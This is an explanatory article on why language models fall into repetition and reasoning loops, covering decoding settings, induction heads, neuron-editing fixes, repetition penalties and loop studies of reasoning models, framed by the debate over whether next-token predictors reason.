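# Answer loops in language models and the dispute over next-token prediction and reasoning

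## What do people disagree about when a language model gets stuck in a loop?

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly choosing what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Sometimes a model gets stuck and repeats a sentence until it reaches its length limit, keeps returning to the same mistake, or gives one wrong answer after another. People disagree about what this shows. Some take it as proof that the model only continues text and was never reasoning. Others think the model does reason but has a fault, and they want to find the cause.

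lmccall, a user of OpenAI's developer forum, posted an example of a loop in *What gets a reasoning model stuck on one result?* lmccall had asked GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to recommend a tool that maps how the parts of a software project depend on one another. The model recommended a program called Repotoire, then tried to name a second tool and wrote "Repotoire" again. It added "already used, so move on", then named Repotoire once more. About fifteen lines later it wrote "Repotoire — stop looping", followed by more repetitions of the name. It eventually named a different tool, Depwire, and described it in reasonable detail, but returned to Repotoire when it reached third place.

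That transcript contains both the error and a series of accurate remarks about it. Perhaps something in the model detected the repetition but couldn't act on it, or perhaps the remarks are just what people tend to write after repeating themselves.

### How a model writes

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of "metaphysics", which GPT-4 splits into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The splits don't always make sense. For example, GPT-3 treats 940 as a single token but splits 941 into "9" and "41".

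Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. This is next-token prediction. Multiplying the probabilities for each position gives the probability of a whole text x:

p(x) = ∏ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a model gives "met" a probability of 0.01 at the start of a text, "aph" a probability of 0.2 after "met", and "ysics" a probability of 0.5 after both. The probability of "metaphysics" is then 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.001.

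To produce text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. It doesn't ordinarily delete earlier tokens. If an early token was a mistake, the model can only write a correction after it, which is why the Repotoire transcript shows mistakes followed by corrections.

The pick itself depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a score u for each token, and the software turns the scores into probabilities. With the temperature at t, the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) give in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* is

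p(token i) = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

If the vocabulary had only three tokens, the scores for the next token after "The cat is on the" might be 2 for "mat", 1 for "sofa" and 0 for "roof".

| Temperature | mat | sofa | roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.6 | 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lower temperatures make the most probable token more likely to be chosen. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes chance from the choice of tokens, but it doesn't by itself force a loop, because each step adds a token to the text and so gives the model a new input.

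### How developers train a model

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer starts with a network whose parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, have random values, and feeds it a very large body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the quantity to minimise as −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over the whole training text. The penalty at a position is about 0.7 if the model gave the true token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of 0.01.

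The result is a base model, which continues text and does little else. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. It treated the question as half a sentence from a history book and invented a president who resigned under fire. Piper grants that GPT-2 is weak even for a text predictor, but the behaviour is typical because in ordinary text a question is often followed by something other than its answer.

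The developer then does instruction tuning, which means training the model further on example instructions with suitable responses until it follows requests such as "answer in iambic pentameter."

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In one common version, people rank responses, and the developer trains a second model to predict their rankings and supply the scores. For mathematics or programming, the score can depend on whether the answer is correct.

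Many current models write a chain of thought, which is the working before the final answer. Reasoning models are trained by their developers to write a long one. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses DeepSeek-R1 as an example. The chain consists of ordinary tokens, so each step becomes part of the input for later steps. Reasoning models often restate the problem, check a line, or drop an approach and start over as part of their working. Some repetition is therefore normal, and it is a loop only when it no longer makes progress.

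### Three claims in "it only predicts the next token"

People who say a language model only predicts the next token may be making a claim about its output, its training, or what happens inside it.

The sentence is true as a claim about output, because the model produces probabilities for one next token before and after every stage of training. A reader who replied to Piper that models "in all stages of production are next token predictors" was right in this sense. But this form of output rules out very little. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that the product formula above can express any probability distribution over sequences of tokens, including the distribution of what a careful mathematician would write. This does not show that a real model comes close to that distribution.

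As a claim about training, the sentence describes pretraining well but later stages much less well, because reinforcement learning scores whole responses. During pretraining, the model always receives the true earlier tokens, even when it would have guessed differently, but when it writes, it receives its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes and repetitions. This difference matters for loops, and Bachmann and Nagarajan complain that the debate constantly confuses these two situations.

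Piper and the blogger Scott Alexander have argued publicly with readers who think the later stages merely shift the model's predictions. The philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) argue in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* that those stages change what the model is for. Their example is Play-Doh, which was first sold as a wallpaper cleaner. Children played with it, the makers added colours and moulds to suit them, and it became a toy. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but the philosophers say it remains a product for displacing water because the company never reworked the basic formula for lubrication. Developers do rework language models to answer questions and give advice, so the philosophers compare them to Play-Doh.

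The claim most people care about is that, inside the model, there is nothing between the input and the output except a record of which words tend to follow which. The extreme case is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block imagined in 1981, which holds a convincing conversation by looking up replies that programmers stored in advance. Almost nobody would call that machine intelligent. Millière and Buckner propose treating "the model is like Block's machine" as the default hypothesis and seeing whether evidence can refute it.

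Nobody disputes that language models output predicted tokens, but some people treat this as proof of a claim about what happens inside the model. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the Redescription Fallacy. A piano is a set of hammers hitting strings, yet it can still produce harmony. Alexander makes a related point about training in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Evolution shaped human brains for reproduction, but a person doing sums isn't thinking about reproduction. None of this proves that the computation inside a model is sophisticated, and finding out requires examining the model.

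People in the same conversations often call a model a "stochastic parrot", which is a different criticism because it means that the model has no access to the meaning of what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues note that a system could in principle predict words and still be sensitive to meaning.

### How researchers look inside

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer changes long lists of numbers before passing them on. Three tools for studying those numbers are relevant here.

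The logit lens converts the numbers from a middle layer into token probabilities, as though the model had stopped there. In GPT-2, these probabilities often come close to the final prediction well before the last layer. However, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the method fails to give plausible predictions for some other models, including BLOOM and GPT Neo.

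A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a concept or an output. They can record when it appears, and strengthen or suppress it to see whether the text changes. In its February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, used features to examine emotion-related activity while the model struggled to settle on an answer.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model got from one prompt to one output. Its nodes are mostly features, and its arrows estimate how much each feature contributed to the next. Researchers build the graph from a simplified stand-in for the model, so they check it by altering features in the real one.

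### What a reasoner does after it fails

Goal-directed behaviour means choosing actions because they lead to an outcome, and changing them when they no longer do. The classic illustration comes from the psychologist William James's *The Principles of Psychology* (1918, preface dated 1890). Iron filings move towards a magnet along a fixed path, so whether they reach it is a matter of luck. If someone covers the magnet's poles with a card, the filings press against the card forever and never go round it. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet, but if someone builds a wall between them, he keeps the same goal and changes his path by climbing the wall.

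A model that reasons and one that only predicts the next token look the same until an attempt fails. A loop therefore looks like useful evidence, because it records both the failed attempt and what the model did next.

Pipis and colleagues describe a case that fits the test well. They gave OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model, a competition problem about eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions and the digits in the even positions must each add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit but still required the other three even-position digits to add up to 18, which would force the last digit to be zero. The model wrote that this was a contradiction, started again, and made the same mistake about five more times. Up to this point it resembles the filings, but it then changed its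 approach by introducing a new mistake.

### The kinds of loop

In a verbatim loop, the model repeats the same string of text until it reaches its output limit, as OpenThinker3-1.5B did on another problem with "the word is the same as the pair sorted". In a self-correction loop, also called a doom loop, the model rejects each answer right after writing it and never reaches a final one. Answer swapping is replacing one wrong answer with another, often after a user objects. Answer thrashing is Anthropic's term for switching back and forth between two candidate answers within one response. *Answer Thrashing*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model repeatedly writing 81.0 milliwatts when its own reasoning pointed to 405 or 810. The model also wrote, "I keep writing the wrong number!"

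These kinds of loop overlap. In the Repotoire transcript, the same word keeps coming back, as in a verbatim loop, but with a new rejection each time. Other researchers classify loops differently. *Circular Reasoning* (2026), for instance, divides the repetition of reasoning models into numerical loops and statement loops.

### The argument from loops

Set out in steps, the argument that loops reveal what language models are goes like this:

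1. A system that was reasoning towards an answer would notice that it was repeating itself, and would stop or try something else.
2. A language model in a loop does not do this.
3. So the model is not reasoning.

Many people go further and conclude that the model's internal computation is only next-token prediction. People make similar arguments from failures other than loops. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called an Apple paper on failures of reasoning "pretty devastating to LLMs", while admitting that the paper's argument had a weakness.

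People also give a theoretical reason to expect the second premise to hold. Bachmann and Nagarajan report the common criticism that these models cannot recover from their own errors. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong token in a run of 200 is over 86%, and every later token builds on the mistake. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that the model may still have learned a good plan that it fails to carry out while writing.

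The first premise depends on whether "would" means "always would" or "usually would". If it means "always would", a single loop is enough to reach the conclusion. Otherwise, the conclusion depends on how often models loop and whether a single lapse shows that an ability is missing, which is the old distinction between performance and competence.

The second premise combines noticing a loop with stopping it, and a model can do one without the other. A model that repeats itself verbatim shows no outward sign of either, but GPT-5.4-mini wrote "stop looping" and kept looping. People who think it didn't notice have to explain those words as imitation, while people who think it did have to explain why noticing made so little difference. The transcript fits both accounts, so the dispute turns to what causes the loop and what happens inside the model during it.

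People who see loops as a fault in a system that does reason can point to a possible cause. Pipis and colleagues attribute loops largely to errors in learning. The useful next step was hard to learn and restating something was easy, so restating became more probable. If that is right, better training should reduce loops. Someone who thinks the model only imitates reasoning can accept all of this and reply that a better imitation would also repeat itself less.

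## Why does a model repeat the same words?

Verbatim loops are the simplest kind and the best understood. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the openings of web documents and had it write 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens. With greedy decoding, 73.66% of the continuations ended in a loop, meaning a phrase of at least two tokens that appeared three or more times at the end. The figure was 0.28% for human text.

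Models repeat words partly because of how the software picks tokens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but that sequence almost never occurs. Greedy decoding has a similar problem because it takes the most probable token at every step, and people don't write that way. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so they keep choosing less predictable words.

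Drawing tokens at random according to the model's probabilities cut repetition to 0.22%, but the text became incoherent. Each unlikely token has a tiny chance, but there are tens of thousands of them, so one comes up fairly often. The researchers proposed nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.95 and draws only from that set. With this method, repetition was 0.36% and the text was much more coherent.

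The probabilities also change during a loop. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Break the Loop*, trained a model about the size of GPT-2 Large on Wikipedia articles, then fed it the same sentence up to 100 times in a row. They compared, for example, the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens. Further copies raised the probabilities more, until they levelled off. The researchers call this the self-reinforcement effect. It appeared even with strings of random words, although the probabilities rose faster with ordinary sentences.

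### How a model copies

Only 0.02% of the sentences in those Wikipedia articles repeat the sentence before them, so the model had few loops to learn from. But copying on a smaller scale does help predict the next word. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article that mentions Michael Jordan. The next time "Michael" appears, the following word is probably "Jordan" again, rather than "Jackson" or "Faraday".

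Models do this kind of copying with induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. An attention head is a component that brings information from earlier tokens into the computation at the current one. Copying "Jordan" takes two heads in different layers:

1. When the model processes "Jordan" the first time, a head in an earlier layer adds a record that the previous token was "Michael".
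2. When "Michael" appears again, an induction head in a later layer matches it to that record and raises the probability of "Jordan".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training, which would explain why random words also reinforce themselves. It can also repeat a whole sentence, because once the model has written "Jordan", the rule favours whatever came after "Jordan" last time, and so on for each word that follows. Each repetition adds another copy for the model to copy from.

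There is good evidence that induction heads cause copying. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) disabled 32 of them in each of several models, and three of the models began to paraphrase text they would otherwise have copied. The evidence that these heads cause runaway loops is less direct, and they don't work alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found induction heads in all eight small models it tested, but disabling the MLP, another component in the same layer, affected copying about as much as disabling the heads, or more. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the mechanism also becomes more complex in larger models.

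Researchers also disagree about whether repetition comes from the training text or the trained network. In 2023, Li and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on more and less repetitive text and found that more repetitive text led to more repetitive output. In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, Vera Zúñiga (2026) compared 17 models that were already trained. Each model receives only the last two tokens, adds the most probable next one, and repeats the process. Two of the models, from the Pythia and GPT-Neo families, have about a billion parameters each and were trained on the same text. Both ended up at the line break more often than at any other token. From there, Pythia tended to write line breaks forever, while GPT-Neo always moved on to something else.

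So the training text alone doesn't explain why a model repeats the same words. The test is very artificial, though, and Vera Zúñiga grants that a comparison of finished models can't refute an experiment that changed the training data.

### Why a loop is hard to leave

*When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the chance that a loop survives several more repeats as the product of the chances of continuing at each one. The numbers in this table are invented.

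| Repeat | Chance of continuing | Still looping | Still looping if the chance stayed at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 40% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.95 | 38% | 13% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 38% | 6% |

Nearly all the escapes happen in the first two rows. If the chance of another repeat then stays at 0.99, a loop that has repeated four times has about a 37% chance of repeating another hundred times.

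Real models can give a repeated token far higher odds than that. Chen and Wang tested eleven models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on sentences repeated up to 200 times. By the end, the odds in favour of a typical token in the loop were about 400 to 1 in Llama 3.2 3B and about 65 million to 1 in Gemma 2 9B.

Nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues proposed as a remedy, can make an established loop impossible to leave. With a threshold of 0.9, a token whose probability reaches 0.9 is the only one the software can draw. If each repeat in the table were a single token, a run that reached the third repeat would be stuck while the probability stayed at or above 0.9. In Chen and Wang's tests, between 71% and 100% of the repeated passages got stuck in this way, depending on the model.

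A tiny chance of escaping a loop helps little in practice. At a temperature of 0.6 and with its normal settings, the small model Qwen3-4B looped until its length limit in 59 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists. At the same temperature but without nucleus sampling or any similar cut-off, it did so in 53. Also raising the temperature to 1 reduced this to 24. With normal settings, the model looped in 21% of structured outputs but in none of its ordinary prose.

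This explains the continuation of a loop better than its start, especially in a long chain of thought. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026) reports that correcting two tokens near the start can disrupt a loop, so a small early difference may determine whether the model enters one.

More repetition doesn't always strengthen a loop. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies models that fail to keep repeating a single word when asked to. After 50 repetitions of "as", Pythia-12B began to explain 3D printing.

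One explanation starts with the first token of a text, which normally receives an unusually large share of attention because of a few neurons in an early layer. After a long run of one word, the first layer's output for that word becomes almost the same as for a first token, so the same neurons activate and disrupt the later computation. In Llama 2, this took about 1,000 repeats. Holding one neuron at its normal value largely fixed the problem and changed scores on standard tests by less than two points. However, some words never caused the problem, and parts of the mechanism differed between models.

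### The Gemma 4 study

Researchers at the company EdgeRunner AI tried to remove verbatim loops by editing a few components of a finished model. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, worked with four of Google's Gemma 4 models: E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B. They used eight prompts that ask for lists:

- the 88 constellations
- the 151 original Pokémon
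- the episodes of *Firefly*
- the episodes of *The Wire*
- the Marvel films from 2008 to 2023
- the US presidents
- the EU member states
- the noble gases

Each model answered every prompt eight times with a chain of thought and eight times without.

Some responses repeated a short phrase word for word until the length limit. In others the numbering continued but the entries all became the same answer. When asked to list the constellations in alphabetical order, E2B gave 47 mostly correct entries and then "Volans" for entries 48 to 88. Volans is a real constellation, but only Vulpecula comes after it alphabetically, so the model had almost reached the end of the alphabet with 41 numbers still to fill.

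E2B looped on the constellations in 7 of 8 responses without a chain of thought. E4B did the same on *Firefly*, which has only 14 episodes, so a model can loop even when the list is short. Across all the prompts, loops were detected in 51 of 512 responses, and five of the eight prompts produced none. A chain of thought sometimes made loops more common. 31B looped on *The Wire* in 5 of 8 responses with a chain of thought and in none without one.

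To find components to edit, the researchers estimated how much each neuron raised the probability of the repeated token. They then tried switching off, strengthening or reversing the highest-ranked neurons, and kept the edits that worked best on whole responses. In the 26B model, they switched off "experts", sub-networks that the model uses only for some tokens.

Sometimes the best place to edit was away from where the repeated word appeared. In one E2B loop, the model gave the first part of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Disabling one component in layer 13 cut this to 0.017, but edits around there didn't stop the loop. Reversing one neuron in layer 10 stopped it, even though switching that neuron off changed the probability at that point by less than 0.0001. The researchers think the neuron's small effect built up over hundreds of tokens.

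They then tested the finished edits on prompts and random seeds they had not used to choose the edits. Each model wrote 96 responses before its edit and 96 after.

| Model | Edited components | Loops before | Loops after |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 6 | 1 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 18 | 2 |
| 26B | 3 experts | 9 | 6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 13 | 3 |

In total, loops fell from 46 to 12 out of 384. This is good evidence that small edits can reduce loops on these prompts, but weaker evidence that they would work elsewhere. Four of the six held-out prompts were rewordings of the originals, and every loop occurred on those four. The edit to 26B did no better than switching off experts at random. E2B also became less accurate on lists with a fixed answer, where its share of correct entries fell from about 80% to 70%. The single-neuron edit in the study's title removed all 13 of E2B's loops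 on the original prompts but only reduced those on the held-out prompts from 6 to 4.

When the researchers repeated the ranking on other loops in the same model, different neurons ranked highest, even for the same prompt. They did not find a general "loop circuit", so they treat the ranking as a way to find candidates for editing.

With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the larger models also got stuck correcting themselves. On the three hardest prompts, the edit to 31B cut verbatim loops from 24 to 10 out of 48 responses. But the number of responses in which the model was still correcting itself when it ran out of tokens rose from 6 to 26, and fewer responses finished. One of 31B's attempts at *The Wire* kept returning to the title of a single episode and included the words "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly". Lazaridis and colleagues suspect, but did not establish, that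 the model couldn't recall the title, in which case stopping the repetition would not produce it.

### Why penalties damage code

The usual quick fix is a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. In the common version, the software divides a positive score by a number such as 1.3 and multiplies a negative score by it. This is a problem for text that has to repeat itself. Code reuses commands, and JSON, a format for exchanging data, needs a closing bracket for every opening one.

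Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a correct closing bracket has a score of 20 and a wrong token that hasn't appeared yet has 17. A penalty of 1.1 lowers the bracket's score to 18.2, which is still the higher of the two. A penalty of 1.3 lowers it to 15.4, and greedy decoding picks the wrong token. In *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties*, Hollows (2026) had a coding model write JSON to match 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the outputs were valid, compared with 95.5% at a penalty of 1.1 and only 23% at 1.3.

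Lazaridis and colleagues saw the same kind of damage when they asked E4B for a long program in Rust. At a penalty of 1.3, at least 20 of 30 attempts contained invented or invalid code. For example, after using the real command "writeln!", the model switched to "writable!", which doesn't exist. The larger 31B didn't have this problem, so the damage depends on the model.

More selective penalties work better. DRY, for example, penalises a token according to the length of the repeated passage it would extend. Chen and Wang found that DRY still lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because calculations often reuse expressions. They instead based the penalty on how many times the same continuation had already occurred. Accuracy returned to normal, and only 1 of 1,800 structured outputs looped until it reached the length limit.

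Developers can also train a model to avoid repetition. Unlikelihood training penalizes the model for giving a high probability to tokens it should avoid, such as ones that have already appeared. In Xu and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, the basic version cut the share of repeated sentences from 14.5% to 7.4%. A stronger version cut it to 0.05%, but the text often had little to do with the prompt. With both versions, feeding the model repeated sentences still made further repeats more probable.

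Xu and colleagues trained their model on artificial loops and taught it to give the repeated text a lower probability with each copy. Repeated sentences fell to 2.85%, and the model also became slightly better at predicting ordinary text.

### Is a model in a verbatim loop still reasoning?

A model can repeat the same words when it is mostly copying its own earlier output. By the hundredth copy of a sentence, the next token depends mostly on the earlier copies, and the user's question can have little influence.

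Copying can explain the loop without explaining the rest of the output. E2B could not have copied its first 47 entries from the constellation prompt, which contained no constellation names. Recalling those names is a different process from repeating "Volans" 41 times, though recall isn't reasoning.

Verbatim loops are also poor evidence that next-token prediction is to blame. A higher temperature, a better penalty or an edit to three neurons can reduce them without changing the training task. A model that predicted human text perfectly would rarely start a loop, because people rarely write them. But if a text already repeats a sentence fifty times, a fifty-first copy may well be the best prediction.

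Someone who doubts that models reason can still object that a system with a purpose would stop repeating itself, however probable the earlier text made the repetition. The better evidence for that objection is 31B's attempt at *The Wire*, in which the model wrote that it was looping and then kept looping.

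## Why do models trained to reason go round in circles?

Developers train reasoning models to check their own work, which only helps if the model eventually stops. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), Marjanović, Patel and colleagues describe a case where it didn't. They asked DeepSeek-R1 how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if Pierre, Rosa and Thomas want to sit together. The model treated the three friends as one block and got 720, which is correct. It then fixed Pierre's seat and put the other two on either side of him, which gave 240 because this method only counts the arrangements with Pierre in the middle. The model kept comparing the two methods, got 240 again on its thirteenth pass, and reached a third answer, 480, on its twentieth.

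The researchers call it rumination when the model re-examines an idea it has already examined. They measured it partly by counting repeated five-word strings, and found more of them on harder mathematics problems. They doubt that the re-checking reflects real monitoring, since the model often reopened conclusions it had just confirmed. However, DeepSeek trained R1 partly on chains of thought that people had filtered and corrected, so the model may have picked up some of this habit from those examples.

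Going back can still be very useful. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. If it starts afresh every time, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) proves that a model that can see its failed attempts needs far fewer, as long as it can often identify the earliest wrong step. Ruling out that step also rules out everything built on it. If the model finds mistakes only in the second half of its solution, its chance of getting the first step right doesn't improve for about the first thousand attempts. The proof also assumes that the model never restarts from a step it has already rejected, because otherwise it could go round in circles forever.

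### How often reasoning models loop

Pipis and colleagues tested nine reasoning models on 60 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures, with a limit of about 30,000 tokens. A response counted as looping if the same string of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. A looser definition, ten tokens repeated ten times, mostly added false positives, such as a calculation that kept using the same fraction.

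Most of the models came from distillation, which means training a model (the student) to predict text that another model (the teacher) wrote. With greedy decoding, the results were:

| Model | Teacher | Responses that looped |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 49% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | DeepSeek-R1 | 37% |
| Distilled Llama 8B | DeepSeek-R1 | 54% |
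| OpenThinker3-1.5B | QwQ-32B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | QwQ-32B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | (itself a teacher) | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | o3-mini | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini, then reinforcement learning | 45% |

Larger models looped less than smaller ones in the same family. Most models also looped more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

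The two Phi-4 models did the opposite and looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer, presented it, and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that point more often on easy problems. So some loops begin after the reasoning is over and are weak evidence of how well the model reasoned.

OpenThinker3-1.5B looped about seven times as often as its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that had learned to reproduce its teacher's text perfectly would loop as rarely as the teacher, and this gap is one reason Pipis and colleagues blame errors in learning. However, such errors explain the gap better than they explain why QwQ-32B loops at all.

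Loops are also common when small models write code. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) tested seven such models with greedy decoding and a limit of 32,000 tokens per task. Of the responses that ran out of tokens before the reasoning ended, 94% contained a loop. Qwen3-32B ran out much less often than Qwen3-8B.

### Two failed attempts

Pipis and colleagues examined two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's loops closely. One occurred on a problem that splits the letters A to L into six random pairs, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and then sorts the six words. The question is how likely the last word is to contain G. A useful step is to deduce that if it does, no pair can consist of two letters after G, because that word would come later in the list. The model correctly counted the possible pairings but never took this step. It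 explained several times that each pair is in alphabetical order, restated the question several times, then went back to explaining the alphabetical order until it ran out of tokens.

The other problem was the one about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, where the model reached the same contradiction about six times before a new mistake led it to look for three digits that add up to 17. It found all three possible sets: 8, 6 and 3; 8, 5 and 4; and 7, 6 and 4. It only had to count them and move on, but it kept listing "7 + 6 + 4 = 17" and "7 + 5 + 5 = no" until it reached the limit.

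In the letters problem, the model repeats an easy step and avoids a harder one. When it keeps reaching the contradiction, it attempts the harder step but makes the same mistake each time. Pipis and colleagues reproduced both patterns in small networks, using a puzzle that Bachmann and Nagarajan had designed for another purpose.

### The star graph

The puzzle is a map with several separate paths leading out from one central point. The model receives the connections in random order, the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write the path from the centre to the goal. For example, suppose the centre is 7, the goal is 9, and the connections are:

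4→9, 7→3, 12→6, 5→4, 3→12, 7→5

Going forward from 7 requires a choice between 3 and 5. Working backwards from 9 is easier because only 4 leads to 9, only 5 leads to 4, and only 7 leads to 5. The answer is 7, 5, 4, 9.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found that ordinary next-token training doesn't teach this. During training, the model receives the correct earlier part of the answer. To predict the 4 after 7 and 5, it can find the connection that starts with 5 without using the goal. They call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

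The shortcut works at every step except the first one out of the centre. Once the model has learned the shortcut, only that first step is left to teach it to work backwards. But getting the first step right takes a chain of look-ups, and one wrong look-up usually makes the answer wrong, so training almost never rewards a partly correct method.

The researchers trained GPT-2 Large on 200,000 of these puzzles until it fitted them perfectly, then tested it on new ones with the same layout. It solved 48.9% of puzzles with two paths, 19.4% with five and 10.3% with ten, about what it would get by guessing the first step. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

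They then changed the training in two ways. When GPT-2 Large had to write the path backwards, it solved 99.6% of puzzles with five paths. The other method, teacherless training, replaced the earlier part of the answer with dummy tokens, so the model had to work out the whole path from the map. GPT-2 Large then solved 99.0% of puzzles with five paths and 97.8% with ten. But this method failed on puzzles with 20 paths or very long paths, and it rarely worked for networks without pretraining.

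Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, also succeeded by training models to predict several tokens at once. They proved that a simplified network trained this way attends to the goal first and traces the path backwards. So these networks can carry out the solution, but they don't learn it from ordinary next-token training. Bachmann and Nagarajan did not test very large models, and they say it is unclear whether ordinary text causes the same failure.

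### Why the easy step wins

To make the puzzle more like a chain of thought, Pipis and colleagues added a starting point before the centre and trained a network on walks through the map instead of direct paths. At each point, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Jumping back stands for restating the problem or beginning again. A network that learned these probabilities perfectly would never loop under greedy decoding, because moving forward is always more probable.

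But suppose the network can't tell which path out of the centre is correct. Their Proposition 3.1 works out what it will learn. Let p be the probability of the easy step in the training text, and let n be the number of paths, each correct equally often. The network has to use the same probabilities every time, q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the paths. Its average training penalty is

L = −p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) Σ log qᵢ

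The probabilities must add up to 1. At the lowest penalty, moving a little probability from one option to another can't help, which means that

p / q₀ = ((1 − p) / n) / qᵢ for every path i.

In other words, each option's probability is its share of the training text multiplied by the same constant. The shares already add up to 1, so that constant is 1 and

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p) / n.

With p = 0.3 and five paths, the network gives the jump back a probability of 0.3 and each path 0.14 (0.7/5). Greedy decoding therefore jumps back, although the training text moves forward 70% of the time. The walk then returns to the centre, where the same thing happens again. With two paths, each would get 0.35 and the network would move forward, but with three or more it jumps back.

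Real networks take the whole walk so far as input, so they might do better than this. Pipis and colleagues trained one with about 85 million parameters on maps with five paths. With greedy decoding, it reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, compared with 20% for guessing, and it often went back and forth between the start and the centre. On maps with shorter paths, the same kind of network learned the correct step and didn't loop. Smaller networks looped even on the shorter paths. A two-layer network returned to the start about 10 times per puzzle, and a one-layer network 53 times. These figures come from the corrected version of the study, for which the researchers fixed a bug and retrained their small networks. The main conclusions didn't change.

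The proposition also suggests why reasoning models can loop more than ordinary chat models. Restating and starting over are common in the text reasoning models learn from, so p is larger. This is harder to test in a real model, because nobody can list all the possible next steps or say exactly how probable each is.

### Why the same mistake comes back

A network can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks choose a path at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if they haven't found the goal. With five paths, a network that had learned this perfectly would give each a probability of 0.2. In practice, a trained network makes small errors, so one path might get 0.22 and another 0.18. These errors tend to stay the same each time the walk returns to the start, so greedy decoding keeps choosing the same path. The network solved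 only 44% of the puzzles this way.

Pipis and colleagues think the network repeats a choice partly because it preferred that path from the start, not only because it copies its earlier choice. The path it ranked second also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive visits, even though greedy decoding never takes the second-ranked path. When they changed the training walks to slightly favour untried paths, the network stopped repeating itself and solved every puzzle.

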